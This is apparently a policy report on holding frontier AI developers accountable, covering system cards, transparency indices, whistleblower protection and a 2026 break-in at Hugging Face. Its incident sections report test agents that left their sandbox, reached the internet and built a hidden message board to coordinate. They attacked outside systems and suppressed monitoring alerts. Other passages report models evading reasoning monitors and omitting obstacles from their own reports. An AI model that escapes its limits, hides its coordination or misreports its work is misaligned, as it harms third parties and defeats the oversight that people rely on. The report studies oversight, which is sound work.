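| Step | What usually drops out | Good reasons | Weaker reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| From developer to evaluator | Customers' data, model architecture, most training records, what staff know but never wrote down | Privacy; protection against theft | Reluctance to have a problem found |
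| From evaluator to published report | Recipes for misuse, trade secrets, staff remarks the developer won't confirm, comparisons between companies | Public safety; fair competition | Embarrassment; the evaluator's wish to be invited back |
| From published report to reader | Raw results, test questions, the exact version tested | Developers could train on published questions; unfiltered models are dangerous | The cost of preparing data for release |

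Among the good reasons for withholding information, privacy is the easiest to accommodate, because an evaluator can publish how often a model misbehaved in customers' conversations without quoting any of them. Security justifies withholding the details of an attack, but it seldom justifies withholding the fact that the attack worked. Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge, because only someone who has seen the withheld information can tell whether a rival would gain from it.

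### How system cards treat outside tests

In its chapters on alignment and monitorability, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued on 3 September, gives far more space to OpenAI's own tests than to outside ones. Monitorability is how easily people or software can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Judging by the contents list, the two chapters run to about 51 pages, and OpenAI's own tests fill about 48 of them. UK AISI's alignment tests get about two pages, Apollo Research's less than one, and UK AISI's monitorability tests about one.

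OpenAI reports its own monitorability results for each test environment. The outside tests have separate sections under the testers' names, but these are too short for a full account of methods and results. Page counts are a crude measure, though, because OpenAI runs far more tests than anyone else, and a short summary of a good outside test may be more useful than 20 pages on weak internal ones.

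The same card has less than a page on OpenAI's internal use of Astra and about a page on its training. A later part does use records of internal coding work to forecast misbehaviour, but the space given to internal use still looks small given that the Hugging Face break-in began inside the company.

In the November system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI describes some outside work in its own words. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Sequitur Research, which asked the model to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. OpenAI reports this alongside internal tests that nobody else can reproduce. One of them, Bio-Probe, asks the model to predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. This makes it a better test because the model can't have read the answers, but readers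 have to trust OpenAI's scoring.

Anthropic sometimes reports outside evaluations even more briefly. The executive summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk from automated research as low and adds that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a nearly identical sentence. Findings can be consistent with a claim because the evaluator tested it thoroughly and agreed, or because the test was too short to show anything else. Anthropic could also have accurately described METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report as "consistent" with its assessment, but that would have hidden METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument.

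System cards do contain bad news. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also disclosed that the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that it was the first model the company had released to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI's safeguards are probably inadequate, gives the company credit for admitting that the model reached this level. Without the card, outsiders would know much less about these problems.

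When testers publish their own results, readers can compare them with the card. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute warns that it had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do. It published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 came out and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra did.

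Figures from independent evaluators can also be misread. SecureBio reports that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on a virology test, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. The score leaves out questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the knowledge a person could get by defeating the safeguards. Quoting it as a measure of ordinary use would exaggerate the danger.

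A developer could fix the worst of this with little effort by letting each tester approve the sentence about its work and by linking to the tester's own report on the day of release. Testers would need to finish their reports by then. SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, more than it had for GPT-6 Astra but fewer than the 20 that AEF-1 suggests.

### What the transparency index counts

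Several groups have tried to measure how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. Its questions range from training data and computing power to risk mitigation and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition found for this report, covers 13 companies.

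AI companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

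The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much less transparent companies have become. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the researchers changed the questions for the first time in 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how customers use models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is too large to attribute to the new questions without looking at its answers.

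The rise in 2024 came from reports that companies prepared for the researchers, in which they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is encouraging, because it suggests that companies had withheld some information only because nobody had pressed them for it.

The index measures disclosure, so a developer that openly described weak security could in principle earn points that a secretive developer with strong security would miss. The ranking also partly reflects who a company's customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses are considerably more open than the others, and that they average about five times as many points on training data and other inputs. Business buyers can ask for such information before they sign a contract. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that IBM discloses a lot,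 but it is very little evidence of whether IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

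OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only just over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The weights may still have been protected, since companies have a good reason not to publish details of their security. The group also included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, whose businesses are very different, so the average is weak evidence about frontier developers. The study is better evidence that the commitments were badly designed. Nobody had asked the companies to show that they were keeping their commitments, and the public still can't tell which companies are careful about security.

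### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is meant to assess safety as well as openness. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents, test results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

Only 10 of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. The table compares grades in that domain with those for existential safety, which covers how well a company is preparing for the most extreme risks.

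| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at preparing for extreme risks, and the gap was widest for Anthropic, the most open of them. The institute's summary shows that the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen since the previous edition in December 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode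 before governments had a lasting alternative.

These grades depend heavily on the reviewers. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the seven agreed. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as do some of the reviewers, and a less worried panel might have graded existential safety less harshly. A company that publishes little and skips the survey also gives the reviewers less to credit, so a low grade can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as bad practice.

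eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs in use. They are also already old for this field, because the reviewers saw nothing from after 3 June. The July break-in at Hugging Face and the agreements to embed evaluators both came later.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All of these measurements rely on what companies put in writing. Employees can tell an outsider what the documents leave out, for example that a team skipped a test or that a manager overruled a warning, but they risk their jobs by doing so.

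On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company also accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the material or the recipient.

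Balesni and Korbak blame their communication with outside evaluators. In an open letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to protect open discussion of safety concerns and preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

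OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so and that they would not discuss the details in public.

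Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. All three researchers had posted critical or alarming opinions about AI in September, apparently without punishment. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But tolerating opinions on social media is different from tolerating disclosures to an evaluator, who can use the information to test the company's claims.

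Both accounts may be largely true, since a researcher could break a rule by sending an evaluator something relevant to safety. The important facts are not public: what the researchers shared, whether the recipient already had permission to see it, and whether OpenAI has treated similar breaches the same way when no evaluator was involved. Korbak had dealt with METR and Redwood Research during their six days at OpenAI's offices in the summer, but the Journal did not report that his dismissal was connected to that work.

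OpenAI could let an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides read the investigation and publish a short conclusion. This would protect the researchers' privacy and the company's secrets. It would also help the evaluators now starting work there, who need employees to know which conversations are safe to have.

### Whom the law lets employees tell

American law protects some disclosures, but only to a short list of recipients. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide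 an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, but it does not list METR, Apollo or other private evaluators among those who can receive protected reports. An employee who gives the same facts to an evaluator working in the same office, outside the company's approved procedures, may have no protection under SB 53. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who disclose it to a non-profit.

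The protections also cover only a narrow range of subjects. A researcher who thinks a company rushed a test, or described it too favourably in a system card, may not be able to point to a specific danger or a broken law. An embedded evaluator most needs to hear about these everyday matters.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed federal protection for employees who report AI security flaws or violations to their managers, regulators or Congress. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect reports to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, public disclosures, for example when an earlier report led to no proper action.

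Company culture can weaken even good written rules. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from similar agreements after the terms, which had threatened their vested shares, became public.

Legislators could close part of the gap by adding evaluators to the list of permitted recipients, if they are engaged by the developer or approved by the state and have agreed to confidentiality. Employees could then raise a concern with an expert without first judging whether it is serious enough for the Attorney General. Companies would reasonably object that staff could use a safety concern as a pretext for revealing valuable secrets. Imposing a duty of confidentiality on evaluators, with penalties for breaking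 it, would answer most of that objection.

### More publication or private audits?

People who want companies to publish more argue that outsiders can trust only what they can check. More readers also find more mistakes, and some, like the one METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, show up only in the raw data. Published results would let customers compare companies, a comparison that METR's joint report on four developers deliberately avoided.

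The first argument for private audits is that a company will more readily show an auditor its training records, unfiltered models and internal disputes if it knows they will not appear in the press. Staff may speak more freely, and managers have less reason to keep awkward assessments out of writing. In financial audits, investors likewise read a short opinion and never see the evidence behind it. Few members of the public could interpret a frontier developer's evidence anyway.

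The comparison with accounting supports the case for keeping audits confidential less than it first appears. Investors can rely on an auditor's short opinion partly because a public inspector and the courts can hold the auditor to account. Frontier AI has no equivalent inspector yet, so when a developer chooses its own evaluator and the audit is confidential, the public has to trust the developer's choice.

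Publishing some of the evidence in full, such as instructions for evading DNA screening, would be reckless, and publishing much of the rest would be pointless. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example to follow. It gives the dates of access, the versions tested, the refusal rate before and after OpenAI's fix, and a review of the work against AEF-1. Readers can learn how serious the weakness was without learning how to exploit it.

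The same approach would suit most audits. Evaluators would publish their conclusions, their main figures, any disagreement with the developer and a list of what the developer refused to show them. A public authority would receive the unredacted report, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for some documents, so that somebody without a stake in the company could check whether the redactions hid anything important. Redactions made on commercial grounds could also expire. The amount of computing power used in a training run may be a valuable secret when the run finishes, but two years later rivals would gain much less from knowing it, and it could still help researchers check the auditors' conclusions.

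## Who answers when the checks fail?

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor that must explain its conduct, a forum that can question and judge it, and possible consequences. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The public record of the break-in is unusually detailed, which makes it a good case for applying the definition. OpenAI explained a great deal, but it mostly chose what to explain. State officials then tried to compel it to explain more. Four months after the attack, no court had ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

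### From the first sign to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including one it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for these tests. The agents were supposed to work separately from one another and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates when these restrictions failed.

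On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and the agents came to use the store as a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The company then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and from 11 to 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently looking for clues about how the test was scored.

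Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. By then, OpenAI's agents had also gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI made that connection. OpenAI credits its own investigation. Software developer Simon Willison, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that the company contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that this had already happened. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI claims to have found out from Hugging Face. These accounts may be compatible if OpenAI's alarm started the inquiry and the conversation with Hugging Face settled it. About eight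 weeks passed between the first internal sighting and when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's technical report to conclude that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Pressure for an explanation grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted more details. OpenAI promised a technical report after it finished a review overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee and conducted with outside advisers. By 4 August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general had written to Altman telling OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion.

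### An investigation by invitation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

The two sides settled on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

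OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

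To check whether this material was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Such a check is very valuable because a company could otherwise shape the conclusion by choosing which records to hand over, without saying anything false.

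Three people could not read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each (the word fragments that models process). They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. In a later post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt called the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

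Wijk and his co-investigators never caught the model lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would probably have refused to let a rival's system read its confidential transcripts.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

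### What the investigators were not asked

The investigation's biggest limit was that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, or whether the company's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July.

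The report therefore explains the agents' conduct in detail but says little about the company's. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI is the actor, and an account of its conduct would have to explain why nobody followed up the sighting in May and why the tests resumed in July. OpenAI's blog post addresses these points briefly and says the company is still reviewing them. The outsiders had no mandate to question OpenAI's answers.

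Shortly before starting this investigation, METR published a list of what a thorough one would need. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR's investigators got most of the records and the interviews. They could not run the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using it. The investigation's scope did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

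Even so, the exercise was better than what usually follows a corporate failure. OpenAI gave outside investigators access within nine days of the disclosure, provided more data when they complained, and allowed them to publish the terms. Wijk and colleagues call it an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for finding out what AI agents did, but it should not become the model for judging a developer. The agreed scope left out most of the company's own conduct, and an investigation by invitation can go ahead only on terms the company accepts.

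### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It had contacted Hugging Face within about a day of linking its agents to that attack.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to California's complaint, the access to non-public data on Australian government websites occurred in June. If the Medicare portal was one of those websites, more than two months passed before OpenAI told the government about it.

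OpenAI may have needed some of August to work out what its agents had reached. But the difference between the two cases should worry other potential victims. Hugging Face had detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI noticed anything, so it could check OpenAI's account against its own logs. An organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in depends on the developer to tell it, and the developer decides when it is certain enough to do so.

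The outside investigation could not have filled this gap, because it excluded attacks on targets other than Hugging Face. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would not have filled it either, because it requires developers to report incidents to a state agency but not to notify the organisation whose systems their model entered. Requiring developers to warn victims within a few days, even before the facts are complete, would be a simple improvement.

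### What followed, and who imposed it

| Date (2026) | Consequence | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI locks away the main model, delays training runs and strengthens its safeguards | OpenAI |
| By 4 August | A demand to preserve evidence | Attorneys general of 15 states |
| 26 August | Publication of OpenAI's report and the outside investigation | OpenAI, and the investigators it invited |
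| September | A Senate inquiry into the break-in | Senator Josh Hawley |
| September | Confirmation of an investigation into the AI industry | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| September or October | A subpoena for information | California's Attorney General |
| 16 November | A lawsuit | California's Attorney General |
| 16 November | Agreements with four outside assessors | OpenAI |

The FTC's investigation is only loosely a consequence of the attack. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, but it covers several companies, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. OpenAI's agreements with the four assessors are also hard to attribute to the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. The lawsuit came on the same day and cannot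 have prompted terms that the parties had been negotiating for weeks.

California's suit is the most serious response so far. It names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group, and makes two claims under laws that are not specific to AI. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed its models. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community.

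The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

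In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the published reports and the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during tests, but it is a better argument for suing other companies too than for excusing OpenAI.

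The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. The state could count violations in other ways, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would be the main sanction.

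### Who got the better answers?

Nearly all of the explanation came through the network, but only the state made binding demands. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and it could have ended them at any time.

The state can compel answers but has not necessarily learned more. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the company gave three invited researchers far more than it gave the attorney general, probably because the researchers had agreed to let OpenAI edit what they published, while the state could use what it received to sue.

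The state obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents, which the invited investigators had no mandate to look for. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the Attorney General's complaint that OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents.

Using a company's own disclosures to punish it may make the next company disclose less. The lawsuit cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, a problem outsiders might never have discovered. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

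American aviation deals with the conflict by separating the two jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel evidence, but it does not punish anyone, and courts may not admit its reports in lawsuits for damages. Regulators and courts decide who is to blame using evidence they gather themselves. A similar body for AI incidents could ask the questions that OpenAI and its investigators agreed to leave out, and companies would have less reason to fear the answers. Congress would have to create it. Lau and colleagues describe proposals for the new Congress that would achieve part of this, including compulsory incident reporting and a government power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

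### Questions without a veto

| Who | Can question the developer | Can judge its conduct | Can punish it or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board and its safety committee | Yes, with internal access | Yes | Yes; it can delay a release or replace executives |
| Invited evaluators | Within the agreed scope | On the agreed questions | No; they can publish, subject to redaction |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | They can bring allegations | Only through a court or a settlement |
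| Courts | Yes, once somebody sues | Yes, with binding effect | Yes |
| Congress | Yes, by subpoena and in hearings | Publicly, without legal effect | Only by passing a law |
| The European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, by fines or by restricting a model in the EU |
| Customers and insurers | As far as their contracts allow | For their own purposes | They can take their business or their cover away |

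Invited evaluators are the only outsiders in this table who routinely see a frontier model before its release, but they can't delay the release. In May, METR warned that agents inside OpenAI and three other companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. This was close to what happened in July, but none of the companies was required to act on the warning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the outside investigators described their unanswered questions about the attack.

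Developers sometimes act on what evaluators tell them, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning. ITPro reports that OpenAI also decided on its own not to release its next Astra model after an agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. The company made the decision in both cases.

There is an argument for leaving evaluators without a veto. A small evaluator with one could hold up a product worth billions of dollars because of a faulty test, and developers would become far more careful about which evaluators they let in. But somebody outside the company should be able to act on an evaluator's warning before the release. Nobody in the United States can do this quickly. An attorney general can ask a court for an order, but that requires evidence the evaluator may not be free to share.

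### Many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, it is often hard to identify anyone clearly responsible, because many people contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. The break-in fits his description well. One team at OpenAI trained the models, and another noticed the message board in May. The security team rebuilt the software store in July without knowing about the sighting. Outsiders contributed too, since the test included impossible tasks and some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed online. Each could truthfully say that their part would have been harmless without the others.

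A network involves more parties. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, METR and Redwood examined the agents, and a board committee oversaw the review. Anyone who asks whether the safeguards were adequate could be sent from one party to the next, and the outside researchers would be right to say that their work did not cover this.

In such cases, Bovens writes, a forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, each member, or only the individuals personally at fault. California has mostly chosen the first, so it doesn't have to trace every decision. The suit also leaves room for 100 defendants whom the state has not yet named. Holding the company responsible makes sense for AI developers because outsiders can't see who decided what. But shareholders then pay the penalty, and a manager who ignored a warning may keep the same job. Naming a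 senior person who must sign off each high-risk test would make the second approach possible too.

### Who speaks for the public?

The political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos gave the standard democratic criticism of governance networks in *Problems of Democratic Accountability in Network and Multilevel Governance* (2007). Elected representatives have little presence in networks, and the public can barely see what happens in them. Decisions spread over several levels of government, so voters can't tell whom to blame. Members answer mainly to their professional peers in the network and much less to the people their decisions affect.

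Most of his description applies to AI, though it was not about AI. Californians can vote out their attorney general but not METR's leadership, the directors of a developer or the staff of the Frontier Model Forum, though these people have more influence over how developers test models. Australians whose health records might have been at risk have even less say, because neither the companies nor the officials pursuing them answer to Australian voters.

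The affected people also had no part in the July investigation. Hugging Face's customers would presumably want to know what the agents took, but the extent of the compromise was one of the topics the parties excluded. The evaluators had good technical reasons to focus on the agents' reasoning, which few others could interpret. But a customer representative might have asked for a different seventh question.

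Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* proposes further oversight by independent boards, civil society groups, academic laboratories and user councils. Its author was a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The Board has 21 members from around the world and now chooses new ones itself. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its broader recommendations, and Meta provides all of the Board's funding.

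The Oversight Board shows that a company will sometimes accept a binding decision from outsiders, but it is a weak precedent for frontier AI. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a video, while a developer that postpones a model could lose its lead. A board of users also could not have interpreted 1,300 transcripts, but it could have helped decide what the investigators should ask and demanded a public answer to each question, which seems the more realistic role.

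### The case for several watchers

Defenders of network governance reply that several forums with partial powers may work better than the single forum with every power that critics look for. The legal scholar Colin Scott argued in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) that overlapping checks can make up for one another's failures. The break-in gives this some support. Hugging Face noticed what OpenAI had missed, and the outside researchers got a fuller dataset than the one OpenAI first offered. California then brought out a count of incidents that neither of the August reports was designed to provide.

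Overlapping checks help most when they draw on different evidence. Suppose each of three watchers would catch a given failure half the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If they all read the same developer logs and those logs don't record the failure, all three will almost certainly miss it. Much of the present network depends on what developers record and share, so adding another evaluator may help less than having victims, customers and public agencies monitor their own systems.

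Defenders also point out that bad publicity, insurers and customers can punish a developer even if no official does. OpenAI's bad publicity probably contributed to its decision to admit outsiders so soon. Insurance could work more directly, because an insurer that pays a hacked company's claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, and would have the money and motive to do so.

These sanctions are uneven. Customers can punish a failure only if they hear about it and have somewhere else to go, but other leading developers have had incidents too. A company that discloses its failures also suffers more from publicity than one that keeps quiet. Private pressure is therefore a useful supplement, but it would not have produced the subpoena.

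### Should auditors be liable?

An evaluator that wrongly reassures the public risks its reputation, but the law on who could sue it is unsettled. Financial auditors have faced this question for a century. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an auditing firm had carelessly approved. New York's highest court refused to make auditors liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who might read their reports, because the potential claims would have no limit, but it let the lender's fraud claim continue.

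Courts disagreed about a certifier's liability in a scandal over breast implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to test the products or make surprise visits, but had to act if it had evidence that something was wrong. German courts rejected claims against the firm, while a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. A certifier that examines an AI developer's management system without testing the model could face a similar dispute.

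Liability would give auditors a reason to look harder and would let people harmed by a bad audit sue the auditor. It would also drive away many of the evaluators who know the field best. A non-profit can't insure itself against a catastrophe, so large consultancies would do more of the work. The evaluators that stayed would narrow the scope of their audits and fill their reports with disclaimers. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack took no fee and listed their report's weaknesses at length. It would be perverse if the law made the next team less willing to help.

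A reasonable compromise would hold auditors liable when they knowingly or recklessly give false assurance, and protect them when they make an honest mistake and have disclosed the limits of their work. They also need protection from developers, who can afford to sue over an unwelcome finding even with a weak case. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to rule out such suits. Legislators could write both rules into the laws that require audits. Illinois has until January 2028 to do so. Developers there must then start hiring auditors, and customers and courts may rely on the auditors' reports.
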